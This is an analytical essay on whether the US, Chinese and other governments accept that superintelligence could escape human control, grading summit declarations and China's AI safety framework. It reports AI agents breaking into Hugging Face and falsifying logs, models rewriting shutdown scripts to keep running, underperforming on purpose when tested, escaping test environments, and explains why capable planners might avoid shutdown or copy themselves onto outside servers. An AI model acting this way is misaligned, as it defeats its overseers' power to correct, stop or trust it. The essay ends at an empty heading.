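# Governments' acceptance that superintelligence could escape human control, and what it means for an international agreement

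## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has built one, but many AI researchers and some officials fear that whoever does will face a loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system that acts against their intentions. Most discussion of a joint solution focuses on the United States and China, the two leading powers in AI. In September 2026 their presidents met in Washington and agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open an incident channel, a direct line for alerting each other to serious AI incidents.

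Officials and researchers often claim that governments of very different ideologies, including China's, now accept that superintelligence could escape human control, and that this makes a global agreement possible.

That claim has a factual part and an inference, which need different evidence. What governments have signed, said, made into law and funded can show whether they accept the risk. Whether their acceptance helps to bring about an agreement depends on how rivals behave when they share a fear, and the evidence for that comes from theory, experiments and the history of other dangers. "Possible" is too weak to test, since almost any agreement is possible, so the better claim to test is that acceptance makes an agreement more likely.

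Even if governments accept that superintelligence could escape human control, an agreement may not follow, because shared belief does not by itself meet the other conditions for restraint. If two governments each privately believe this, neither will hold back because of it unless it knows that the other believes it too, knows that the other knows, and so on, which theorists call common knowledge. Each must also prefer restraint when the other restrains itself, which is the defining feature of an assurance game. A government might think superintelligence very dangerous but a rival's superintelligence worse, and therefore race to build it first. Each government also needs verification, a way to check that the other is keeping its word.

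Governments can also make agreements about AI without accepting that it could escape human control. CNA reported in *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, but his government still agreed to set up the channel. A US-China agreement on AI is therefore weak evidence that both governments accept this risk.

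### What loss of control would look like

In July 2026, nearly 700 autonomous agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They did so during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters account relayed by the US broadcaster VOA. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

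Breaking in and hiding the traces do not by themselves amount to a loss of control in the strict sense, which also requires that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down the system. The case would have met that definition if the agents had copied themselves onto rented servers elsewhere, because the copies would have kept running even if OpenAI had switched off every machine it owned.

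An AI system can do great damage without escaping human control. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, gave VOA the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the cause is a malfunction, engineers find the fault, stop the program and repair it, and nothing in the program works against them. Governments have handled malfunctions in aircraft and power stations for decades, so a government concedes very little by admitting that AI can malfunction.

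A system that resists correction is a different problem, because it works around attempts to repair it. This could happen without anyone programming a survival instinct. Developers train a system to reach goals. It can't reach them once it is switched off, and it can reach more of them with more money, computing power and access to other machines. A sufficiently capable planner would therefore have reason to avoid shutdown and gather resources, whatever its goal. One break-in during a test does not establish that capable planners would tend to do this. The falsified logs are still the most telling detail of the case, because concealment hinders the people who might step in.

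Deliberate misuse is not loss of control. A terrorist who uses an AI system to attack a power grid is still in control of the system. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separated accidents and unexpected behavior during AI research from attacks that people carry out with AI. Official statements about "AI risk" often don't distinguish between these dangers, so a reader has to work out each time which one the government meant.

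### Four levels of acceptance

"Accept" is also ambiguous. A minister who mentions a danger once in a speech has in some sense accepted it, and so has a government that closes a laboratory because of it. The scale below grades acceptance by what a government does about the risk. Its example sentences come from an invented government.

| Level | What the government does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
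| 1 | Names the risk | "Advanced AI systems may one day escape human control." |
| 2 | Gives the risk as a reason for policy | "We are drafting an AI law because advanced systems may escape human control." |
| 3 | Commits itself to specific conduct | "To guard against loss of control, from January we will license no large training run until state inspectors have confirmed that staff can shut the system down." |
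| 4 | Bears a cost because of the risk | "In March our inspectors refused our leading laboratory a license on those grounds, and its largest model has stood idle since, while foreign competitors go on training theirs." |

Levels 2 and 3 are the hardest to tell apart in practice. "We will take appropriate measures against loss of control" is worded as a commitment, but it belongs at level 2 because no outsider could tell if the government broke it. The January promise belongs at level 3 because if a laboratory starts a large run in February without an inspection, everyone can see that the government has broken its word.

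Level 4 is stronger evidence because it is a costly signal, an act that a government would be unlikely to take if it did not hold the belief it professes. Governments can profess the belief without holding it. But the government must be making the sacrifice because it fears that superintelligence could escape human control. A government that bans chip sales to a rival gives up revenue and may well cite safety, but rivalry explains the ban just as well, so the ban is little evidence of what the government believes.

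Governments need not move through the scale in order. A government may commit to specific conduct, such as answering a hotline, without ever naming loss of control. Each grade applies to a particular act or statement about a particular danger. If the first invented sentence said "cause serious harm" instead of "escape human control", it would no longer belong on the scale, because it would also fit a biased hiring program or a chatbot that gives bad medical advice.

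### What officials mean by "human control"

Official texts often use the phrase "human control", in at least three senses. The sense that matters for loss of control is people's power to correct an AI system, including when the system acts against them. In military texts, the phrase usually means that a person must approve a decision, as when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government could keep humans in control of that decision while a laboratory in the same country lost the power to correct a system it was training.

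Officials also use "control" to mean state authority over a technology, including who may build it, who may sell it, and what a chatbot may tell the public. This sense is easy to confuse with the first, but even complete authority over its AI companies does not help a state if those companies cannot correct their own systems.

In Washington, Xi called on both countries to ensure that the development of AI is "always under human control," in the English wording of Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. This could mean that engineers must be able to shut systems down. It could equally mean that governments should steer the industry, and the word "development" slightly favors this second reading. Xi spoke of keeping control but did not describe how anyone might lose it, so the sentence on its own reaches level 1 at most, and only on the first reading.

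The Chinese term is also ambiguous. *Kekong* (可控), "controllable," is a standard word in Chinese policy for what AI ought to be, usually next to "safe" and "reliable." But in industrial policy, officials use it in the phrase *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), roughly "independent and controllable," for chips and software that China can make and maintain without foreign suppliers. The worry there is an American embargo. "Controllable" is a correct translation in both cases, so an English reader may mistake a passage about supply chains for one about machines escaping human control.

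*Shikong* (失控), "out of control," is closer to the danger at issue, and China's 2025 framework for AI safety uses it for AI that escapes human control. But Chinese speakers also use the word in everyday speech for a skidding car, an epidemic or a crowd, so an official who warns that AI might *shikong* could mean either a system that resists its operators or a technology whose social effects the state can't keep up with. The context usually makes clear which. When the official mentions systems that copy themselves, acquire resources or seek power, the warning is about loss of control in the strict sense.

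### The American renaming of AI

Since late September 2026, the word "superintelligence" has been close to useless as evidence of what the US government believes, because Trump made it the government's name for all AI. Scholars have used the word since the 1990s for machines that do not yet exist, and *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) calls it "an existing term of art". In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as an intelligence much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills (Reporter.gr, *Ο Τραμπ αλλάζει όνομα και στην τεχνολογία*).

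Trump first complained publicly at the UN General Assembly on September 22 that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake." A week later he ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI," to the extent that the law permits. The third section of the order, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, gives the new term exactly the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already had in federal law: roughly, any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives that humans set. That definition covers spam filters and presumably America.gov, a government website that answers questions about public services. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* noted that the White House used the new term to describe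 the site.

The definition may change. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a new one that reflects the technology's growing capabilities, but only Congress can amend the statute, as the law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Trump has gone further than the order. The firm also cites an October 8 post in which he called anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" "THE ENEMY." He later announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock-market regulator, would soon make the new term mandatory, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026).

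Trump did not choose the name "superintelligence" as a warning. His order praised the technology's "promise" and "limitless opportunities" and did not mention losing control of it. Hindustan Times described the aim as improving public opinion of AI, at a time when 71% of people in a Quinnipiac University poll wanted stricter guardrails. Researchers had long used the word when discussing danger, but Trump used it to promote the technology. The word will appear in far more US documents after September 2026, and the increase will not indicate how seriously officials take the risk.

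It is unclear whether Xi agreed to the renaming. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the White House, in its fact sheet on the September summit, said he and Trump had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence." Under Bostrom's definition, that would be a remarkable agreement between the leaders of the two main AI powers to talk about superintelligence by name. Trump wrote that Xi had seemed to prefer the new name. But Xi had said nothing about it in public, and his interpreters went on using the ordinary Chinese term for AI, according to Reporter.gr.

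The Chinese government did not adopt the American term "Super Intelligence." When a journalist asked about the wording, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson replied that China attaches importance to the US position and respects (*zunzhong*, 尊重) its choice of term, according to the Chinese text that the Communist Party journal Qiushi carried as *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026). China's own list of summit results described a "China-US artificial intelligence dialogue" on AI-related risks and benefits, as the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao noted in *中国外交部：尊重美方“超级智能”提法*, while the White House described a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of SI. The two governments were plainly describing the same arrangement, and the safest reading of both texts is that they agreed to talk about AI in general.

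### What would count as an agreement

"Agreement" also covers a wide range, and the hopeful claim is much easier to defend for the less demanding forms. The least demanding is a dialogue, in which officials meet and compare views. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic goal for the next round in November 2026 was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what each can do at home to reduce them.

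A hotline or incident channel requires a little more. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, described the steps to VOA. Each government would need a domestic rule requiring its AI companies to report serious incidents, because it cannot report incidents it does not know about. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to report to each other, and probably assign technical staff. The September texts contain none of this. Stan (2026) observed in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not even define an "incident" in its fact sheet.

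Beyond the hotline, governments could adopt confidence-building measures, such as regular exchanges about safety practices. They could then issue joint declarations that endorse principles without binding themselves, and later make specific but voluntary commitments, such as testing certain systems before release. A binding treaty would make such commitments legal duties. The most demanding form of agreement is a binding treaty with verification, under which each party can check the other's laboratories, chips or data centers.

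A hotline makes sense to a government that worries only about accidents and hackers, even if it doesn't believe that any machine will ever resist correction. To agree to a treaty against building superintelligence, each side would have to find loss of control likely enough to justify giving up a possible lead, and would have to let the other inspect its industry. In a post that Stan quoted, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance." Trump based his own objection on the lead he believes the United States holds. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters after the summit, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

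## What governments have signed together

Between November 2023 and February 2026, governments issued joint texts on AI at four summits and adopted two resolutions on it in the UN General Assembly. None of these texts is legally binding. But unlike with a national speech, every government that signs a joint text knows what the others have signed, which is a first step toward common knowledge. The size of that step depends on what the text says.

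Much of that depends on auxiliary verbs. A government that writes "there is a risk" concedes that something could go wrong, whereas one that writes "risks may arise" concedes only that there could one day be a risk. Both of the texts that mention control in the relevant sense use the weaker kind of wording.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

At the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK Government. The countries included the United States, China, India and the UK, but not Russia. The declaration states that "substantial risks may arise" from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent."

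Researchers use "alignment" to mean whether an AI system pursues what people want it to pursue, so the phrase does concern people's power over AI systems. But it is mild, since "an issue of control" could also describe a program that misreads an instruction and then lets an engineer fix it. A few lines later the signatories wrote, without the earlier "may," that "there is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm," whether deliberate or not. They attributed that harm to the models' capabilities in general and did not write that a loss of control would cause it.

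The declaration still reaches level 2 on the scale, because the signatories made these risks a reason for policy. They resolved to build "risk-based policies" in their own countries "in light of such risks," and encouraged developers to be open about their plans for preventing "issues of control." They promised nothing that an outsider could check, and agreed to act only "as appropriate." The UK Government, as host, had reason to advertise a success, but it too reported in its press release only that countries had agreed that such risks "may arise."

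Six months later, at a second summit held by South Korea and Britain, the leaders of ten countries and the EU affirmed the importance of working together on the science of AI safety. The UK Government's list of participants in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) does not include China, India or Russia. The next day, ministers from 27 countries, this time including India, and the EU issued a longer text, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024).

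The ministers described the danger far more precisely than anyone had at Bletchley. They wrote that severe risks "could be posed" by a model's ability or tendency "to evade human oversight," including by getting around safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without human permission. This is loss of control in the strict sense, and it includes the self-copying that would have made the Hugging Face break-in a clear case had it happened there. But the ministers hedged twice, saying only that severe risks "could" come from a "potential" capability.

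The ministers also came close to level 3. They planned to work out at what point a model's risks would become severe without safeguards, and to define the capabilities that could cause such risks. They wanted proposals ready for the next summit, in France in February 2025, and an outsider could have checked then whether any existed. But the ministers called this an "ambition," so failing to produce the proposals would not have broken a promise, and the statement stays at level 2.

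China endorsed the vaguer text but is missing from the more exact one, as are Brazil and Ireland. Mexico and New Zealand joined it. China's absence does not show that it objected to the passage on AI evading oversight, since a government can stay off a list for many reasons, and Ireland's absence hardly suggests an objection to language about AI copying itself. Still, the two leading AI powers have not both endorsed the clearest joint description of the danger.

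The two 2024 UN resolutions have much less to do with losing control of superintelligence. The United States led the first, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems*. China led the second, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*, which had over 140 sponsors and American support, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. Both are mainly about spreading the benefits of AI to poorer countries, and both leave out military AI, where rival governments have the most to hide from each other.

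The American-led resolution also mentions "human oversight", but with yet another meaning. The drafters gave the example of reviewing automated decisions, for instance when a bank's software rejects a loan and the applicant asks for a person to reconsider. That right is sensible, but it has no bearing on whether anyone could shut down a system that resists. The resolution's strongest demand is that states stop using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law, which doesn't concern control either.

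The two resolutions contain nearly identical passages on the "improper or malicious" design and use of AI, but the July wording is weaker. The March version states that such conduct "pose[s] risks" and lists them, including accidents. The July version states only that such conduct "could pose potential risks and challenges," with no list. Neither version describes a system that acts against its operators.

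The UN General Assembly adopted the American-led resolution on March 21 and the Chinese-led one on July 1, both without a vote. Adoption without a vote shows only that no member objected strongly enough to force one. It is weaker evidence of agreement than a signature, since a government can let a resolution pass just to avoid a quarrel. According to the UN's summary, the American representative who introduced the March resolution spoke of AI's many "existential challenges," but the resolution itself contains no language that grave.

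At the Paris summit in February 2025, 58 countries, including China and India, signed a declaration, as did the EU. The United States and the UK refused. The signatories called for a global dialogue on AI governance, wider access to the technology and less market concentration, and set up an observatory for AI's energy use, The Brussels Times reported in *Paris Summit* (2025). Loss of control was not among the subjects it reported. A UK government spokesperson complained that the declaration contained too little on global governance, according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. The UK may therefore have refused because it wanted a stronger text, rather than because it had stopped worrying about loss of control.

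The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 has the most endorsers. The AI Impact Summit (2026) listed 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund among them, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later gave a total of 91. It is the first summit text that the United States, China, the EU, the UK, Russia and India have all endorsed. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and does not use the word "risk".

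### The grades

The grades in the table apply only to what each text contains about loss of control. A text below level 1 may still be valuable for other purposes.

| Text | Closest words | How firmly | Of the six, who signed | Who did not | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | "unintended issues of control" | Possibility: risks "may arise" | US, China, EU, UK, India | Russia | 2 |
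| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | "to evade human oversight" | Possibility: risks "could be posed" | US, EU, UK, India | China, Russia | 2 |
| American-led UN resolution, March 2024 | "human oversight," meaning review of automated decisions | Danger not named | Adopted without a vote; the EU has no vote | – | Below 1 |
| Chinese-led UN resolution, July 2024 | None | Danger not named | Adopted without a vote; the EU has no vote | – | Below 1 |
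| Paris statement, February 2025 | None reported | Danger not named | China, EU, India | US, UK, Russia | Below 1 |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | "potential security aspects" | Danger not named | All six | – | Below 1 |

The summits' wording on control became more exact for half a year and then disappeared. One phrase used at both Bletchley and New Delhi shows the change. At Bletchley, the signatories affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks," and of ways to address them, was "especially urgent." In New Delhi, they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important," in a sentence that no longer mentioned risks or ways to address them.

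Governments could have kept believing in the danger and still found no place to express it in the later summit texts. The host of a summit largely sets its agenda, and the names of the meetings changed from "AI Safety Summit" at Bletchley to "AI Action Summit" in Paris and "AI Impact Summit" in New Delhi. India built its summit around seven themes, most of them about development. The number of endorsers also tripled between the first summit and the latest, and most of the newcomers have no laboratory that could lose control of an AI system.

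These texts still provide little support for the claim that governments of very different ideologies share the belief. The United States and China have both endorsed only one that mentions control in the relevant sense, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, and the American endorsement came from President Biden's administration. Russia has endorsed none that mentions it. At most, the declaration shows that Beijing and Washington were once willing to endorse a sentence about "issues of control" together. That is some evidence for the claim, but the sentence is only about risks that "may" arise, and its tentative wording from 2023 is a weak basis for a claim about what both governments accept now.

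### How consensus drafting makes a text vague

Every government that signs a summit declaration must agree to its wording, so any of them can block a sentence it dislikes. Suppose one government wants to declare that advanced AI may escape human control. A second thinks the idea is science fiction. A third believes it, but fears that someone will quote the sentence to justify limits on its companies. All three can sign a sentence about the importance of "security aspects" without learning what the others think.

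A vague text is poor evidence of what governments believe, because it sets only a minimum that every signatory could tolerate. The keenest government may believe much more than it signed, and the most reluctant may believe none of it. Governments can easily gain common knowledge of such a text, but they then know only that everyone was willing to sign it.

The EU's member governments had to approve the Paris summit statement among themselves before the summit. They used a written procedure that opened on February 5, 2025. Officials extended it twice, and all delegations voted in favor on the evening of the 6th, four days before the summit began. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) lists the statement as an "NBI," a non-binding instrument. Any substantive change in Paris would probably have meant going back to all 27 governments, so negotiators had good reason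 to choose wording that nobody would want to reopen.

The New Delhi text was also nearly finished in advance. EU delegations received a revised draft on February 10, 2026, nine days before the summit adopted the declaration. That draft, in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), differs from the final version only in small language corrections and the missing list of endorsers. It already contained the phrase "potential security aspects", so the discussions between presidents and ministers in New Delhi did not change that passage.

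Drafters can avoid this dilution by inviting fewer governments. The group of ministers in Seoul was smaller than the one in New Delhi and did not include China or Russia, and it wrote the most precise passage in the series. But a statement from a small group of friendly governments can't show that rivals agree, which is the claim in question.

### Reports that governments commission but do not approve

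Governments have also asked scientists to assess the danger, and the scientists' wording is much firmer. The nations at Bletchley commissioned a series of reports led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor. The latest, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), drew on more than 100 experts. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, each nominated a representative to its advisory panel.

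A government that nominates an adviser to the AI report does not endorse its conclusions by doing so, because it chooses the person before the findings exist. The nominee can comment on a draft, but the independent experts had full discretion over the content, so the nominating government had no power to change the text and is not bound by it. At the UN's climate panel, by contrast, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. If the AI report had gone through that process, a passage on loss of control would be strong evidence of what governments accept, though its wording would probably be much weaker.

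In the 2026 edition, the experts judged that AI systems could not yet escape human control for good, but were getting better at relevant skills such as working without supervision. The law-firm blog Inside Privacy noted in *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* that they made no specific policy recommendations. The report came out on February 3 and was meant to inform the New Delhi summit, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). A week later, the draft declaration did not mention loss of control.

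The UN General Assembly created a scientific body on AI in August 2025. In its first report, in July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) stated outright, "Reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking." The panel wrote that the risk of losing control of AI agents "grows significantly" as people give systems more agency. It also cited laboratory tests in which AI systems violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and warned that a model may hide its abilities from its evaluators.

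The panel's 40 members include two people each from China and the United States and one each from Russia, India and the UK. Their report does not prove that the Chinese, Russian and American governments agree. The General Assembly appointed the members, but they serve in a personal capacity, and the report carries a disclaimer that nothing in it represents the official position of any government. The members affirmed only "broad" agreement with the findings, so nobody can be sure that those from China or Russia would defend the passage on control.

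The report does help with common knowledge in one respect, since every government now has the same evidence and knows that the others have it. The UN sent it to all 193 member states before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* dated to July 6 and 7. Maria Ressa, who chairs the panel with Bengio, made a similar point when she said that the world "can no longer say we did not know," in The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). But a government can receive a report without believing it, and the Dialogue has produced no known joint text on control that would show which governments believe this one.

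In September the panel published a brief on the Hugging Face break-in. It considered control lost once people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts on its own, which includes systems that people can still stop some of the time. The members saw an immediate lesson about neglected cybersecurity, but they were more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they did. They did not predict a severe loss of control, but they refused to treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable.

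That account of the danger is more candid than any in the six joint texts, and no government had to approve it. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel's findings are not subject to review, even by the UN. A General Assembly resolution that warned of loss of control in the panel's own words would reach level 1.

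## What China has said

The most detailed official Chinese description of loss of control is in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a technical committee has issued in a new version every September since 2024. China doesn't have to negotiate the wording of its own documents with other governments, so they can be more exact than a joint declaration. Xi and the Foreign Ministry have far more authority than the committee, but they have said much less about how an AI system might escape human control.

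### One scenario, three versions

TC260, the committee that draws up China's cybersecurity standards, included loss of human control in its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024). The risk comes last in a long list, under the heading of ethics, just after changing views on jobs, fertility and education. The framework describes an AI that acquires outside resources on its own, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries "to seize control from humans." This is loss of control in the strict sense rather than a malfunction.

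The official English translation seems firmer than the Chinese original, so people who read only the English will probably overestimate how sure the drafters were. The translation reads "there is a risk" of all this happening. But a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), describes the drafters as saying only that it "could not be ruled out," apparently based on the Chinese text.

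The drafters also offered little remedy. They recommended addressing ethical risks by filtering training data to prevent discrimination and by equipping AI systems in key sectors, such as government departments and critical infrastructure, with effective emergency controls. Those controls might help against a system that resists its operators, but nothing in the recommendation suggests that the drafters had such a system in mind.

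In version 2.0, of September 2025, the drafters added a step at the start of the scenario. AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before it acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power. The leap explains how people could lose control of a system even after years of managing their systems well. It is also the part of the scenario closest to superintelligence, since a large enough leap would produce a superintelligent system.

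This time the drafters included remedies, such as circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. The drafters also adopted "preventing loss of control" as a principle of governance. They put human control first in a new appendix on trustworthy AI, where they ask that people keep the final decision at critical stages.

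Version 2.0 also warns of a "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, meaning that terrorists might learn from AI how to build them. That is deliberate misuse rather than AI escaping human control, so this use of the phrase is not relevant here.

The biggest change in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published on September 14, 2026, is that it describes part of the danger as something that has already happened. It cites industry reports of models that refused users' orders to shut down, and that rewrote or disabled the shutdown script so they could continue. It also cites reports of models that noticed they were being tested and did worse on purpose, and of others that broke out of their test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. The framework names no company, but the last case sounds very much like the Hugging Face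 break-in.

They also moved some of this behavior to a different part of the list. In 2024, they treated an AI acquiring resources on its own as a speculative ethical problem. In 2026, they listed a model taking system permissions and outside resources without authorization among the "inherent" risks of AI models, near hallucination (when a model makes things up). The drafters now report some steps toward loss of control as fact, but they still treat a full escape from human control as a separate, secondary risk that "may even" arise.

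The drafters had proposed one-click control as a remedy a year earlier, but it does not work if a model disables its shutdown script. They acknowledge that such behavior poses new challenges for people's ability to control and interrupt AI.

A sentence in the preface has attracted more attention abroad. In The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke highlighted its warning that AI has shown a "self-accelerating trend." The Chinese text describes models that learn and optimize on their own and recursively improve themselves, so that each improvement helps to produce the next. The drafters assert that this trend exists, but they leave open whether the speed and direction of technical progress will outrun human foresight and control, saying only that the question needs "attention and vigilance." That question concerns a whole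 technology getting ahead of people, and only indirectly a system that disobeys them.

The committee's description of the danger has changed more than its priorities. In 2024, it promised timely measures against threats to national security, the public interest and individual rights. By 2026, it had added threats to human survival and development, and called for research into agreed norms on catastrophic AI risks. But promoting innovation is still the "first priority" in version 3.0, as it was in 2024.

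### Who writes the framework, and whether anyone must obey it

TC260 works under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which Sheehan and Singer regard as the strongest of the Chinese agencies that oversee AI and the internet. For the latest version of the framework, TC260 brought together research institutes, companies and two specialist bodies, one of them the CAC's technical support center, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Alibaba and Huawei were among the contributors to version 2.0. The framework is best read as what Chinese experts and companies could agree on with the regulator's approval, not as a decision by the country's leaders.

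The framework isn't law either. The official announcement of version 2.0, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, called it a "technical document." When version 3.0 came out, an interviewer on state television asked how guidance alone could change what companies do. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, replied in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators could still measure companies against it. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) is the same interview in English.

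Sheehan and Singer compare the framework with a US standards agency's voluntary guidance on AI risk, but expect Beijing to turn its version into binding standards much sooner. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 drafted a list of the standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after version 2.0, it invited organizations to help write a formal standard for grading AI risks.

But the first standards from that list to take effect were about labeling AI-generated content. Sheehan and Singer also note that the drive to control politically sensitive content has mainly shaped China's binding AI rules. How quickly China regulates what chatbots say is therefore a poor guide to how quickly it will regulate systems that resist shutdown. However, its May 2026 rules on AI agents do mention "operational loss of control."

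### What Xi has said

Xi proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles for all countries, in October 2023. In a 2024 report, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank, highlighted the initiative's call to make AI safer, more reliable, more controllable (*kekong*) and fairer. The passage lists controllability as one of four good qualities and doesn't mention any way people might lose control. On its own, it falls below level 1.

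The initiative still matters because TC260 wrote version 1.0 to implement it. According to Reuters, that version contained China's first explicit scenario of future loss of control. The committee supplied the detail, under principles the leader had already approved.

Other senior figures came closer to the subject in 2025. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at the World Economic Forum against "reckless competition among countries." Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu called at the UN Security Council for AI that stays under human control at all times, according to *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore. He also spoke about autonomous weapons and terrorists, so he may have meant "control" in the military sense, or in every sense at once.

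At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi said that the speed of AI's advance made it necessary to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control." The translation is from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Xi also called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure that AI is "always under human control." MIRI wants a treaty against building superintelligence, so it has an interest in finding promising signals, but Reuters also reported the words about human control.

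This was Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI, according to a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion among China specialists at Stanford University. The contributor doubted that Xi meant the same thing by it as AI safety researchers do. A day earlier, the Communist Party's leading theory journal had carried an essay with a much wider idea of human control, which included preserving people's judgment and power. In that sense, people could lose control by letting chatbots think for them, even if they could still shut every chatbot down.

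One sign that Xi had the systems themselves in mind is that he distinguished between "inherent and secondary" risks, categories he borrowed from the committee's framework. Inherent risks include flaws in a model's design, and the contributor thought the distinction might show that Xi was worried about them. Secondary risks include AI escaping human control, but they also include AI's effects on society, culture and the environment. Xi's use of the labels doesn't show which of these risks worried him.

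The ambiguity is partly due to vocabulary. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS at Tsinghua University in Beijing, found no Chinese definition of loss of control (*shikong*) as it applies to AI. The paper distinguishes two meanings of the term: a thing stops working according to its rules or people's wishes, or people lose the ability to operate and manage it. Only the second comes close to loss of control in the strict sense.

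### "Fearmongering" and "getting out of control"

In mid-September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, called for slower development of the most capable models, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI made similar calls. Chinese state media reacted angrily. Global Times called the proposals a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China. China Daily called them a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and compared them to a club writing its membership rules before announcing the guest list. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports both editorials.

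On Monday, September 14, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The next day, asked about AI experts' warnings about the technology, he said that countries must "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control," as ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reported.

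The two remarks conflict only if "fearmongering" meant that AI cannot get out of control, which is unlikely. On Monday, a committee under China's regulator published a framework with a principle on preventing loss of control, and on Tuesday Guo cited that framework with approval. Even Global Times, in its attack on Anthropic, argued that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control" in AI development. The complaint was about who would set the pace. A government can accept that AI could escape control and still object when a rival's companies propose to write the rules.

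Guo's remark on Monday doesn't show whether he thought the danger was real, because he was objecting to other people's conduct and could have said the same thing either way. On Tuesday he gave the danger as a reason for policy, which is better evidence that he believed in it. But he also talked about preventing "abuse and misuse," and people can abuse or misuse systems they still control, so it is unclear how much of the statement was about systems that resist correction. Neither remark supports slowing down.

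Tuesday's remark is also less independent than it looks. Guo began with the incredible speed of AI and went on to safeguards against loss of control, just as Xi had in July. Version 3.0 follows Xi even more closely. Its fifth principle lists laws, technical monitoring, early warning, emergency response and the prevention of misuse, and ends with AI always under human control, all in the order of Xi's speech. On this point, the ministry and the committee are mostly repeating Xi rather than independently recognizing the danger. The repetition does show that the bureaucracy treats his wording as the official line.

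### China's grade

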